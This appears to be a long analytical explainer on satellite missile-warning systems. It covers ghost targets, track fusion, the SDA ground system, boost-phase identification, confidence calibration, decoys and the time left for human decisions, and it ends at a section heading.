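Suppose ten missiles and two satellites all lie in one plane. Each satellite has ten sight lines, and each line may cross all ten lines from the other satellite, so there can be as many as 100 crossings, ten at missiles and 90 false. Even if each sight line must belong to only one missile, there are still 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to pair the lines. If all the lines cross, every one of these pairings fits the directions perfectly.

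*Passive Multi-Target Tracking Using the Adaptive Birth Intensity PHD Filter* (2019) calls the false crossings ghost targets. It notes that the association algorithms needed to remove them generally scale poorly with the number of targets, especially in heavy clutter.

Ten missiles would rarely all lie in exactly one plane. With a sideways error of 200 m on each line, two sight lines to the same missile should nearly always pass within about 850 m of each other. If the missiles are spread at random over 100 km at right angles to the plane, two lines to different missiles pass that close less than 2 per cent of the time. That would leave one or two false crossings instead of 90. However, the number of false crossings grows with the square of the number of missiles, so a salvo of 200 over the same width could produce almost 700.

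If the software starts a track at a false crossing, the error can persist. *Probabilistic Data Association-Feedback Particle Filter for Multiple Target Tracking Applications* (2014) tests this with two targets and two sensors that measure only direction. When the tracks start at the false crossing, a standard particle filter never finds the targets, but a filter that weighs the possible pairings of measurements with targets, as JPDA does, recovers after a short time.

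**A third satellite's view** is the most direct test of each crossing. The software calculates where the crossing should appear in that satellite's image and checks for a detection there. *Device-Free Sensing in OFDM Cellular Network* (2021) uses the same logic with radio stations that measure distance. It calculates possible positions from three stations and rejects any that don't match the other stations' measurements.

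A third satellite removes more false crossings when it is well outside the plane that contains the missiles and the other two satellites. Suppose that from there the ten missiles are scattered over 100 × 100 pixels in its image, and that the software accepts a detection within a square of 3 × 3 pixels. Each false crossing then has a 0.9 per cent chance of matching a detection by accident, so on average fewer than one of the 90 remains. If the third satellite is in the same plane, the missiles appear along a line. With ten missiles spread over 100 pixels of that line, about 24 false crossings would remain.

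The test can also reject a real missile if the third satellite fails to detect it. If the chance of detection is 60 per cent per image, as assumed earlier, a check on a single image would reject four real missiles in ten. The software therefore has to compare several images before it deletes a crossing.

Tracking how the remaining false crossings move rules out many of them. Some lie underground, and others accelerate in ways no missile could. False crossings from a salvo flying in formation are harder to rule out because they move with the missiles at first, but the satellites' motion gradually separates the two. A false crossing 50 km from the missiles that cause it would drift relative to them at up to a few hundred metres per second, so ten seconds may be enough to identify it.

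Brightness is weaker evidence that two satellites are seeing the same object. The software can correct for distance, but missiles of the same type look alike, and Dahlgren notes that a hypersonic weapon's upper and lower surfaces can differ considerably in the infrared. Two satellites may therefore measure different brightness for the same glider. Changes in brightness are more useful during a launch, because both satellites should see the motor burn out at the same moment.

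### Combining tracks instead of detections

The ground software has to match and combine whole tracks, because the satellites do not normally send down individual detections. If a faint glider fails the confirmation test on two satellites, the ground receives neither track, even if the two sets of detections together would have been enough to confirm one.

Suppose that two groups of satellites have each produced a three-dimensional estimate of the same missile, x₁ and x₂, with covariances P₁ and P₂. If their errors are independent, the best combination is

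P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹

x = P(P₁⁻¹x₁ + P₂⁻¹x₂)

When two independent estimates are combined, the more certain one gets more weight, and the result is more certain than either. For example, two estimates with errors of 200 m each combine into one with an error of 141 m.

Sensor bias violates the assumption behind this formula. If a sensor always points 100 microradians to one side of where the software assumes, every position it measures at a range of 2,000 km is off by 200 m, and averaging a hundred images does not reduce that error. Engineers have to measure the bias by observing something whose position is known. Loeb and colleagues used aircraft that broadcast their locations, because their infrared cameras could not detect stars or fixed landmarks.

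An uncorrected bias can make one missile look like two. Suppose two groups of satellites have each averaged away most of their random error and report an uncertainty of 50 m in each direction, but their biases put the two positions 300 m apart. The squared distance divided by the combined variance in each direction is 300² / (50² + 50²), or 18. Software using a limit of 16.3, which accepts 99.9 per cent of correct matches in three dimensions, would therefore report two missiles.

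Engineers can prevent this by adding the likely bias to the uncertainty, but then the software may merge separate missiles. If they allow for a bias of 200 m in each direction for each group, the same limit accepts tracks up to about 1.2 km apart, so two missiles closer together than that could become one track.

**Late data** show where a missile was earlier. A missile moving at 7 km per second travels 14 km during a two-second delay. The software can go back to its estimate from the time of the measurement, insert the late measurement in order and redo every later step. This works only if the timestamps are accurate and the computer has kept the earlier data.

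Handover combines these difficulties, because the next satellite may have a different bias and start its track late. If only one satellite sees the missile in the meantime, the missile's distance becomes uncertain again. For example, an error of 50 metres per second in its estimated speed along the line of sight adds 1 km to the position error every 20 seconds. If the next satellite's track does not match the old one, users may see one missile disappear and another appear.

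The error can be much larger when several warning systems fail to match their tracks. A Missile Defense Agency official told Fox News that defenders with uncoordinated systems might think 12 missiles were coming when all the systems were tracking the same one.

### The same information counted twice

Suppose satellite A sends its estimate to satellites B and C. B combines the estimate with its own data and sends the result to C, which now has A's information twice. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion for Large Agile Constellations* (Niziolek, Draves and colleagues, 2026) calls this "rumor propagation" and notes that it happens easily in a constellation whose links keep changing.

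If C treats four copies of one 200 m estimate as independent, it reports an error of 100 m, although the actual error is still 200 m. This double counting makes the gate around the next prediction too small, so the software may reject a correct detection and use it to start a second track for the same missile.

One way to prevent this is to allow only one route for messages between any two satellites, but a single broken link can then cut the network in two. Niziolek and colleagues also describe rebuilding a track from its entire measurement history, which takes a lot of computation. A common alternative is *covariance intersection*, which combines two estimates without knowing how much information they share:

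P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P[ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

The software chooses ω, between 0 and 1, to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. Because the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to one, combining two copies of an estimate with 200 m of uncertainty still gives an uncertainty of 200 m.

Covariance intersection is somewhat less accurate than the ordinary formula when the estimates are independent. Suppose one estimate has an error of 100 m from east to west and 1,000 m from north to south, and the other has the reverse. The ordinary formula gives an error of about 100 m in both directions, while covariance intersection gives about 141 m, which is still far better than either estimate alone. Covariance intersection does not correct the original uncertainties if they are too small, for example because of a hidden bias.

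### Fusion on the ground or across the satellites

A ground centre that receives every track can record where each piece of information came from. But the centre can fail or lose its connection, so some researchers want the satellites to combine tracks themselves. Niziolek and colleagues simulated both approaches with 108 satellites in low orbit, each able to observe targets and combine data.

In the centralised version, each satellite links its detections into single-view tracks and sends the linked detections to the ground. Software there matches them to existing three-dimensional tracks or combines several satellites' views to start new ones. An extended Kalman filter then updates the positions.

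In the distributed version, one satellite owns each three-dimensional track. The owner tells nearby satellites where to expect the target, and they send it any detection that falls inside the gate. Detections outside every gate go to all the satellites in the area, so that at least one receives views from different angles. Several satellites can therefore start tracks on the same target. The software looks for tracks with overlapping gates, compares their paths and merges duplicates by reprocessing the old measurements. It also transfers ownership to another satellite as the target moves.

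The simulation covers 30 minutes, during which a few dozen targets appear in waves. A target counts as tracked if some track is within 5 km of it. In three of the four tests, the sensors' field of view is only 30 degrees wide, so the system also has to choose where to point them. It does this either centrally or through an auction in which groups of satellites bid for targets.

| Sensor view | Who points the sensors | Where fusion takes place | Targets tracked, on average |
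|---|---|---|---|
| To the horizon | Nobody; they face straight down | Across the satellites | 87.3% |
| 30 degrees | Central planner | On the ground | 36.4% |
| 30 degrees | Central planner | Across the satellites | 34.7% |
| 30 degrees | Auction | Across the satellites | 19.2% |

Moving the fusion into orbit reduced performance by only 1.7 percentage points when a central planner pointed the sensors. The narrow field of view had a much larger effect because it covered less than a tenth of the area. The Tracking Layer's wide field-of-view satellites resemble the first row more closely, but the paper does not test ground fusion with such sensors, so it does not show how much distributing the fusion would reduce performance there.

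Replacing the central planner with the auction nearly halved the share of targets tracked, even though the auction's pointing plan scored within 1 per cent of the central planner's on the paper's measure. This is probably because the score depends on how often satellites observe each target, with each further observation adding less, and not on whether two satellites observe it at the same time. A plan can therefore score well but provide too few stereo views.

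There were also many duplicate tracks, which the share of targets tracked does not reflect. In the test with views to the horizon, about half the tracks at any time were duplicates or mixtures of several targets. Ground fusion created fewer duplicates and removed them faster. A missile-warning system that finds 87 per cent of targets but reports some of them twice could give a badly wrong estimate of the size of an attack.

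Niziolek and colleagues leave the study of distributed fusion's main advantages, faster response and resistance to failures, for future work. The gain in speed may be small when the network is working. At the speed of light, a track takes less than a tenth of a second to travel halfway round a ring of seven satellites and down to the ground, although processing adds to this. The stronger argument for fusion in orbit is that it could continue if the ground centre or its links failed.

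### The American ground system

The Space Development Agency plans to combine tracks on the ground in a common system called SUPERNOVA. This system receives messages from each builder's own ground system, called a NOVA, which also monitors and controls the satellites. The agency has two operations centres, which are in Alabama and North Dakota according to Smith's *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites* (2026). Each centre is to have its own SUPERNOVA and a copy of every NOVA.

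GAO reports that the agency did not add the software that combines the tracks, a "tracking data fusion application," to General Dynamics' ground contract until August 2024, six months after the last Tranche 0 launch and 13 months before the first Tranche 1 launch. The same change made the company responsible for connecting the ground system to everything outside it. General Dynamics said it had originally understood its job as building SUPERNOVA and then connecting it to the NOVAs.

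General Dynamics had also planned to reuse a lot of existing software, but it was outdated and did not meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. By June 2024, the estimated cost of the resulting development work had risen from $743,000 to $6.8 million. These are small sums for a programme of this size, but the company also had to add staff to stay on schedule. It had planned to demonstrate in September 2024 that the system was ready, but could not.

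Each of the five Tranche 1 satellite contracts has its own NOVA. The builders could not test the connection to SUPERNOVA in Tranche 0 because the contracts for that tranche did not include it. General Dynamics told GAO that it holds 22 working groups a week to keep the two sides compatible. The agency still had not finished ground testing when it launched the first Tranche 1 satellites in September 2025, so engineers might discover some faults only after launch.

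In January 2026, GAO reported that the agency had yet to demonstrate several capabilities, including the connection between the NOVAs and SUPERNOVA, the laser links, on-board track generation and uncued launch detection. Three-dimensional tracking depends on all of these except uncued detection, since an operator could provide a cue.

Dahlgren had warned about this in December 2023. He called sensor fusion a major and underappreciated source of schedule risk, and expected it to mature only after the satellites were in orbit. He cited SBIRS, where delays to ground systems had contributed to the early cost overruns and delays. He also found that several offices shared responsibility for the ground systems, that the planned constellations would use different data formats, and that the Pentagon had published no comprehensive plan for combining their data. He told SpaceNews that the capacity to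 fuse the data would be a "bottleneck".

GAO's later findings largely support him, although the satellites have been late too. The Space Development Agency has changed its approach for Tranche 3. In April 2025 it announced a $55 million contract with Science Applications International Corporation, which builds neither the satellites nor the ground system, to make the parts work together. Agency officials expect the Tranche 3 ground system to be even more complex than the one for Tranches 1 and 2.

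Until Tranche 1's tracking satellites launch, General Dynamics can test SUPERNOVA with simulated tracks or Tranche 0 recordings. SUPERNOVA cannot produce a three-dimensional track from Tranche 1 data until at least two of those satellites are in orbit and have the same missile in view.

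## Identifying what a track is

A three-dimensional track gives an object's position and velocity, but a commander also needs to know what the object is, where it came from and where it will come down. Software works this out mainly from the few minutes when the motor burns, by comparing the track with stored data on missiles. This works fairly well for a familiar missile on a normal path and much less well for a new missile, but the confidence score can be high in both cases.

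### How a missile burns

A rocket gets lighter as it uses up propellant, so a motor with constant thrust accelerates it faster and faster. Van Zandt, in *Boost phase tracking with an unscented filter*, describes a single-stage missile with eight numbers. Four are the time, latitude, longitude and direction of launch. The other four belong to the missile: its exhaust speed U, its tilt just after launch, and its acceleration from thrust at ignition, aᵢ, and at burnout, a_f. After t seconds the acceleration is

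a(t) = aᵢ / (1 − aᵢt/U)

and the motor burns for

t_f = U(1/aᵢ − 1/a_f)

A missile with an exhaust speed U of 2,400 metres per second and an initial acceleration aᵢ of 20 metres per second squared reaches an acceleration of 27 after 30 seconds, 40 after 60 and 80 after 90. If the motor burns out at that point, with a final acceleration a_f of 80, it has added U ln(a_f/aᵢ), or 3.3 km per second, before losses to gravity and air. A second missile that follows the same curve but burns for 100 seconds gains 4.3 km per second and flies much further. Software cannot distinguish the two missiles by acceleration alone until the first one burns out.

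Burn time therefore helps identify a missile. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) gives burn times of about three minutes for long-range US and Russian solid-fuel missiles, four to five minutes for North Korea's older liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, and less than three minutes for its solid-fuel Hwasong-18. Burn time can distinguish the two North Korean missiles from each other, but not the Hwasong-18 from a Russian solid-fuel missile. The launch point is a better guide in that case.

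A missile's brightness drops when one stage burns out and rises when the next ignites, so it shows how many stages the missile has and how long each burns. Once the software corrects for distance, brightness also indicates the motor's size, but only roughly, because the plume spreads out as the air thins.

To choose between missile types, the software can run a separate tracking filter for each and update the types' probabilities with Bayes' rule, as the interacting multiple model filter does for kinds of motion. The software also needs a rule for when it has enough evidence. Almogi-Nadler, Oshman and Ben-Asher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Identification of Theater Ballistic Missiles Using Radar Measurements*, use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running total:

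Λₙ = Σ ln[p₁(zᵢ) / p₀(zᵢ)]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of measurement zᵢ under types 1 and 0. The software chooses type 1 when the total rises above ln[(1 − β)/α] and type 0 when it falls below ln[β/(1 − α)]. The designer sets α, the chance of wrongly choosing type 1, and β, the chance of wrongly choosing type 0.

Suppose the two types differ in acceleration by 2 metres per second squared and each measurement has an error of 4. If the missile is of type 1, each measurement adds an eighth to the total on average. With both error chances at 1 per cent, the test needs about 37 measurements. Reducing α to one in a million raises this to about 110. At one independent measurement a second, the stricter test would take longer than the 90-second burn.

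### The launch point and the impact area

A satellite can locate a missile on the pad from a single sight line, but cloud can hide the first part of the flight. The missile in the example would take about 40 seconds to climb 10 km if it flew straight up. If a satellite first saw it at that height, at an angle of 45 degrees, and the software treated it as still on the ground, the estimated launch point would be 10 km off.

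In *Profile-Free Launch Point Estimation for Ballistic Targets using Passive Sensors*, Tharmarasa, Kirubarajan and colleagues (2012) estimate the launch point by working backwards. Their software combines sight lines from two or more satellites to estimate the missile's state at burnout. It then uses the later measurements to improve the earlier part of the path and extends that path down to the ground, adding uncertainty because the launch time is unknown.

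The impact estimate depends above all on speed at burnout. Aycart Avila (2019) makes the same point about launch vehicles in general, for which it is a matter of safety. On a round Earth without air, the furthest a missile can coast from speed v is Rφ, where

sin(φ/2) = q / (2 − q), with q = v²R/μ

As before, R is the Earth's radius and μ is its gravitational parameter. The table shows how far a small error in speed moves the predicted impact point. The two error columns assume speed errors of 20 metres per second for a good estimate from two satellites and 70 metres per second for a poor estimate from one. The calculation ignores the height the missile has gained and the distance it has covered by burnout.

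| Range | Speed at burnout | Shift per metre per second | With a 20 m/s error | With a 70 m/s error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | 0.7 km | 14 km | 50 km |
| 3,000 km | 4.9 km/s | 1.5 km | 31 km | 110 km |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | 6.0 km | 120 km | 420 km |

An error in direction matters less. At a range of 10,000 km, a sideways error of 20 metres per second moves the impact by about 19 km. If both errors are one standard deviation, a region extending two standard deviations each way is about 480 km long and 80 km wide. That is small enough to identify which part of a country is under attack, but not which city.

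The impact point is far more uncertain before burnout. If a missile with a range of 10,000 km is accelerating at 80 metres per second squared, one more second of burning moves the impact by almost 500 km. The uncertainty may continue after burnout, because some missiles carry several warheads on a small upper stage that releases them one by one on different paths. According to Wright, releasing them has typically taken up to several minutes. For a glider, the software can at best outline the area the glider could still reach.

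### Events that resemble an attack

Most infrared events are not missiles, and most missiles are not part of an attack. The next table lists the main alternatives.

| Event | Why it may look like an attack | What separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Space launch | Bright plume, several stages | Longer burn, higher final speed, known site, advance notice |
| Missile test | The same missile | Direction, impact area, advance notice |
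| Fire or gas flare | Strong, lasting heat | Stays in one place |
| Explosion | Sudden bright signal | Fades quickly and does not climb |
| Aircraft | Hot, moving source | Slower, roughly level flight, no burnout |
| Re-entering debris | Fast, hot and high up | Descends, slows down, often breaks apart |

A good track makes it easy to tell fires and aircraft from missiles, because fires don't climb and ordinary aircraft don't reach several kilometres per second. Explosions are also easy to tell from missiles, but they are hard to tell from each other. In *Reproducibility, Distinguishability, and Correlation of Fireball and Shockwave Dynamics in Explosive Munitions*, a thesis from the US Air Force's graduate school, Steward tries to determine the type and size of munitions from how their infrared emissions change over time and across wavelengths. The fireball also depends on the age of the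 explosive and how it was set off, so two munitions of the same type can look different.

Space launches take longer to recognise. A rocket bound for low orbit typically burns for eight minutes or more and reaches 7.8 km per second, only about 10 per cent faster than the long-range missile in the table above. For the first few minutes, its launch site and the published launch schedule may be better evidence than its track.

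No infrared feature distinguishes a missile test from other missile launches. The software can calculate that a missile will land in an empty stretch of ocean, but it cannot determine what the missile carries or why someone launched it.

### Stored profiles and learned classifiers

Profile matching compares the track with stored curves of height, distance or acceleration for each known missile. It needs little data, and engineers can see why a match failed. But in *Trajectory prediction for ballistic missiles based on boost-phase LOS measurements*, Yeddanapudi and Bar-Shalom (1997) list inaccurate thrust profiles among the main difficulties in predicting a missile's path from satellite sight lines. Tharmarasa and colleagues say that the assumed profile differs from the real one in most scenarios, which normally leads to large errors. Even a known missile can differ from its stored profile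 if it flies a steeper or flatter path.

Software can track a missile without a profile. The patent *Process for estimation of ballistic missile boost state* describes a Kalman filter that follows a missile through burnout without any information about its type. This avoids errors from a wrong profile, but the filter has to estimate from the measurements what a good profile would have supplied, and it does not identify the missile.

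A learned classifier finds the distinguishing features itself from labelled examples. Dichter, in *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, describes a tool that classifies the type of rocket and where it is heading (for instance, into orbit or back to Earth) from a stream of positions and velocities. It still compares the track with stored sequences, but it uses dynamic time warping, which lets one sequence stretch to fit the other. The distance between them builds up step by step:

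D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

If the stored brightness values are 2, 4, 8, 8, 3 and the observed ones are 2, 2, 4, 8, 8, comparing them in order gives a total difference of 11, although the second sequence is only one step late. Time warping matches the observed values to the first four stored values with a difference of zero. But stretching can also hide a real difference in burn time, which is one of the best clues to a missile's type.

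*Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the US Space Force accepted new missile-warning ground software for operational use in September 2025. An executive at SciTec, the supplier, says the software uses machine learning "throughout the stack" and detects more and stealthier threats sooner. He gives no figures, and it is unclear whether machine learning is used to identify missiles or only to help detect them.

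### What a confidence score means

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the software is right. Of all the tracks scored at 90 per cent, 90 per cent should turn out to be what the software reported. Engineers usually sort past results into groups with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |acc_b − conf_b|

For group b, n_b is the number of tracks, acc_b is the share that were correct, and conf_b is the average score. N is the total number of tracks. If a group of 1,000 tracks has an average score of 95 per cent but only 850 are correct, its average score is 10 percentage points too high.

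Filters without neural networks can also be overconfident. Van Zandt simulated 250 launches, with four observations of each, and found that his filter underestimated its uncertainty about the launch point. He had deliberately made the first estimate cautious, but the filter became more overconfident with each update. The east-west uncertainty it calculated averaged 1,474 metres, yet one estimate was off by 7,247 metres, almost five times as much. The median error was 884 metres in the same direction, probably because the filter's model of the missile ignored the Earth's rotation.

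**Unfamiliar missiles** cause a worse problem, because the probabilities of the known types have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the software knows two types of missile, A and B, and initially assigns them equal probabilities. It then tracks a third type, whose acceleration is 5 standard deviations from A's and 7 from B's. This acceleration is very unlikely for either known type, but it is about 160,000 times more likely for A than for B, so Bayes' rule gives A a probability of more than 99.999 per cent.

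An "unknown" category can correct this. If the software gives it an initial probability of 1 per cent, spread evenly over a range of 100 standard deviations, the same measurement makes "unknown" 99 per cent likely. For a real missile A measured one standard deviation from its stored value, the software would still give A a probability above 99.9 per cent. Adding the category takes little computation, but it works only if the new missile differs from the known ones in something the software measures.

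Neural networks commonly have the same weakness. They turn each class's raw score into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all classes, so only the differences between scores matter. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88 per cent, and a difference of 4 gives it 98 per cent. An input much brighter than anything in the training data can increase these differences and so raise the network's confidence, even though the network has less basis for its answer.

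Public calibration tests of missile classifiers seem to be rare. The closest recent evidence concerns networks that detect targets in single images. Pang and colleagues found that one such network's detection rate fell from 93 to 77 per cent on an unfamiliar dataset. They measured accuracy rather than confidence, but confidence scores calibrated on the first dataset would very likely have been too high on the second.

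A score can also mislead because attacks are rare. Developers might train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and find that it is right 99 per cent of the time when its score is 99 per cent. If only one event in 10,000 is an attack once the system is in service, the same score means the chance of an attack is about 1 per cent. Developers can correct for this if they know how rare attacks are, but nobody has a good estimate of that during a crisis.

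### Too few examples

Some missile types have flown only a few times. With burn times from only three flights, the true spread could be anywhere from half to six times the observed spread, even if burn times follow a bell curve. A learned classifier needs many more examples than that. Countries also often test long-range missiles on unusually steep paths to avoid flying them over their neighbours, so the recorded flights may not look much like an attack.

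Governments keep precise infrared signatures secret because an adversary could use them to disguise its missiles, so university researchers and most companies rely on simulations. The US Air Force can also imitate a missile's plume physically. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Expands Missile Signature Characterization Capabilities* describes a burner towed behind an aircraft, which sprays a liquid that ignites on contact with air. Engineers can change the mixture and flow to imitate missiles of different sizes and with different propellants. The burner provides real sensor data with a known label, but it moves like an aircraft, so it cannot reproduce a missile's acceleration or staging.

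Developers can simulate as many training examples as they like, but the examples will all share the simulator's mistakes. A classifier trained on simulated launches that left out the Earth's rotation, for instance, would learn the same bias as Van Zandt's filter, and testing it on more launches from that simulator would not reveal the bias.

Data sharing is a further obstacle. At a conference on 23 March 2026, Devin Elder of Northrop Grumman said that agencies have sensors that could help missile defence but are reluctant to share their raw data. SpaceNews reported his complaint in *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026). The headline is somewhat misleading because Elder was talking about live data for combining tracks, and the article does not quote him on training data.

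Via Satellite (2026) reported on the same panel and confirms the substance of this account. Elder called the problem political or bureaucratic rather than technical and blamed classification, different legal powers and concerns about data quality. Organisations prefer to release finished products that they can vouch for. Paul Wloszek of L3Harris added that even within infrared sensing, companies had interpreted the same standards differently. Both men work for companies that would benefit from more government data, but neither report of the panel gives a reason to doubt them.

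The same reluctance would also harm training, because a finished product contains only the events that analysts accepted. Training a classifier also requires the events they rejected, especially those that looked most like missiles.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's call for software

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited companies to offer software that combines data on missile and space threats and scores the results. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* says that existing tools have trouble separating closely spaced objects, following emerging threats and keeping threat models current. The software would take in satellite images, radar, video and classified reports, and send its results to people and directly to other machines.

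| Requirement | Target |
|---|---|
| Delay from arrival of data to display | 5 seconds at most, ideally 2 |
| Normal data rate | About 20 to 30 megabytes a minute |
| Peak data rate | Up to about 5 gigabytes a minute |

These rates suggest that the software will work mostly on data that other systems have already filtered. Thirty megabytes a minute is 4 megabits a second, the same rate as the track messages from the notional constellation of 100 satellites. The peak is about 670 megabits a second, less than a third of the rate at which one of those satellites produces raw images. The delay target covers only the last step. A missile at 7 km per second travels 35 km in five seconds, on top of the distance it has already covered while satellites and ground stations processed the data.

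DIU asks for confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from. Companies must document their training and test data and how they generated it, and DIU prefers those that can use synthetic data to evaluate future threats. These requirements are sensible given the shortage of examples. But the call sets no numerical target for accuracy or calibration, only a preference for "significant" improvements over existing systems. Companies must also demonstrate their software in an unclassified environment, which presumably rules out using real secret signatures at that stage.

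The call for the planned system specifies only open standards and non-proprietary output formats, though Military Times describes the system as open-source. Outside researchers may therefore never see the code.

### Deception

An adversary can try to change how a missile looks, add objects that resemble it or create extra events. A launch is hard to hide because a large rocket produces a large plume, but its burn can be shorter. Wright cites Pentagon studies showing that designers could build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute. Such a missile would give the software a third as many images as one that burns for three minutes, and its burn time would not match any stored profile of an older type.

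Wright also describes cheap decoy boosters without nuclear warheads, launched together with real missiles. Software that reports these rockets as missile launches is correct, but the launch count then overstates the number of warheads. Wright argues that a defender could not tell the decoys from the real missiles by the time it had to commit interceptors.

Deception gets easier after burnout because space has no air to slow a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so the two follow the same path. Wright cites a 2011 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, in which a dozen US and foreign missiles could release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. Sensors then have to tell decoys from warheads by differences in temperature, brightness or movement, all of which an adversary can try to reduce.

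Silberman, in *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, derives the probability that an infrared classifier picks out the wrong object. In the simplest case, warheads and decoys differ in one measured feature by d standard deviations, both vary along a bell curve, and the software draws the line halfway between them. The chance of misclassifying any one object is then

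P_error = Q(d/2)

With d = 4, the software misclassifies 2.3 per cent of objects. In a group of 20 decoys, it would mistake at least one for a warhead about 37 per cent of the time. If the adversary makes the decoys half as different from warheads, so that d = 2, the error rises to 16 per cent. The software then mistakes about three of the 20 decoys for warheads and has a one in six chance of mistaking a real warhead for a decoy.

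Measuring several independent features helps because the adversary has to imitate all of them. Using four equally useful, independent features instead of one doubles d, which would undo the adversary's gain in this example. But features such as brightness and temperature are rarely independent, and a classifier trained on old decoys may not work on new ones.

Wright concludes that decoys in space remain an unsolved problem despite decades of work. His paper is a critique of space-based interceptors, but his argument about decoys rests on physics that applies to any sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's DIU asked for low-cost sensors that can distinguish decoys from real threats, and that it hopes to demonstrate them in orbit within two years.

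## What people decide once the algorithms have filtered

Several groups of people judge a missile warning before the US president hears of it. They can reject what the software reports, but they cannot easily recover data it has discarded. They have some time to ask questions about an intercontinental missile, but almost none if an interceptor has to hit the missile while its motor is burning. Most rules on human control cover the decision to use a weapon and include little about the evidence behind it.

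### From the track to the president

The outline of the US warning chain is public, but many of its procedures are secret. The chain for the geosynchronous satellites starts with crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Their reports go to the Missile Warning Center, also in Colorado, and then to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that decides whether North America is under attack.

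| Who | What they see | What they can query | What they must declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite warning crews | Single infrared events and tracks | The sensor's condition and, for older satellites, the data behind an event | Whether the event is a missile launch |
| Missile Warning Center | Reports from satellites and radars | Other sensors and the crews that run them | Whether the reports fit together, and what the missile threatens |
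| NORAD commander | Number of missiles, launch and impact areas, arrival times | The warning centre and intelligence on the wider situation | Whether North America is under attack, and with what confidence |
| President and advisers | A short briefing with options | The commanders on the call | Whether and how to respond |

Each group sees less of the original data than the one before. Only the crews can look at the infrared data itself. The NORAD commander can ask them whether a sensor has been having problems, and the president can ask the commander how sure he is.

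The Tracking Layer's satellites will not normally send down raw images, so a crew that doubts a track could compare it with other tracks but might not be able to see the cloud edge or plume that produced it.

Link capacity does not make this choice necessary. On the notional satellite, ten seconds of images of a 100 × 100 pixel patch around a suspected missile come to 14 megabits, which a radio link at 100 megabits a second could send in about a seventh of a second. If the satellite still had the images on its recorder, a crew could request the patch and see it almost at once. There seems to be no public information on whether the Tracking Layer will let crews do this.

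### How much time they have

The time available depends mainly on where the missile starts and how steeply it flies. The next table gives calculated flight times for a coasting missile. These times are slightly too short because the calculation leaves out air resistance and the time the missile takes to reach full speed. The last column subtracts an assumed seven minutes: one to form a reliable track, three for the crews and NORAD to assess it, and three to assemble and brief the leadership.

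| Missile | Range | Flight time | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental | 10,000 km | 32 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Submarine-launched, most efficient path | 2,000 km | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Submarine-launched, flatter and faster path | 2,000 km | 7 minutes | None |

A president who wanted to launch US missiles before they could be destroyed would have less time than this, since the order has to reach the crews and the missiles have to leave their silos. If that took five minutes, the president would have to decide within 20 minutes in an intercontinental attack, and would have no time if the missiles came from a submarine on the efficient path.

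Faster software changes these figures only a little. If it cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president would have 27 minutes instead of 25 in an intercontinental attack. The two minutes would matter much more if the missiles came from a submarine, but a president could also wait until after impact to decide. The United States keeps missiles on submarines at sea partly so that it can retaliate after an attack.

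Interception during boost, however, leaves little time for a person to decide. A long-range solid-fuel missile burns for about three minutes. If detection and tracking take the first 60 seconds, a space-based interceptor flying at 6 km per second can reach a missile up to 720 km away before burnout. If a person then takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the reach falls to 540 km and the area that each interceptor covers falls by 44 per cent. The defender would need almost twice as many interceptors in orbit to make up for it.

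The Pentagon hopes to act even sooner. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that a space-based interceptor could hopefully stop a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. On the same assumptions, the interceptor would have 30 seconds to fly and could reach 180 km, but a 30-second approval would use up all of that time.

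### Approving, supervising and judging

"Human in the loop" usually means that a weapon does not fire until someone approves. "On the loop" means that the system acts on its own while someone watches and can stop it. Defense One (2025) reports that an industry speaker, Wald, wants to move people from the first role to the second in missile-defence fire control. He expects this to cut the number of people needed from a dozen to two.

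A supervisor has less influence than an approver when time is short. If 200 missiles rise within ten minutes and the system assigns an interceptor to each, a new engagement starts every three seconds on average. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand each engagement could examine fewer than a third of them, and the rest would go ahead because nobody objected in time.

The warning crews and the NORAD commander judge whether the evidence in front of them shows an attack, and mostly do neither of the jobs described above. Software has already selected that evidence, so they can judge it carefully and independently and still be wrong.

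Suppose an adversary launches 100 missiles, and the software reports 90 of them along with 10 false tracks. An ideal reviewer would reject the false tracks and approve the real ones, but the other 10 missiles would still be missing from the display, perhaps because they were too dim for the threshold or because the software pruned the right hypothesis. Requiring a human to approve every action would not help detect those missiles.

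Filtering can also make a false alarm look convincing. If a filter mistakes glint for a group of missiles and drops the images that would have revealed the mistake, the reviewer sees several consistent tracks with high scores. Reviewers are therefore much more likely to catch a false report that is obviously implausible than one that looks plausible.

*The New Republic*'s *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* makes the related argument that assurances about humans in the loop draw attention away from an earlier stage, in which AI predicts launches before they happen. Its account of how such predictions could lead to pre-emptive strikes is speculative, but it is right that a person can control the final order while software shapes the reasons for giving it.

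### Golden Dome's movable setting

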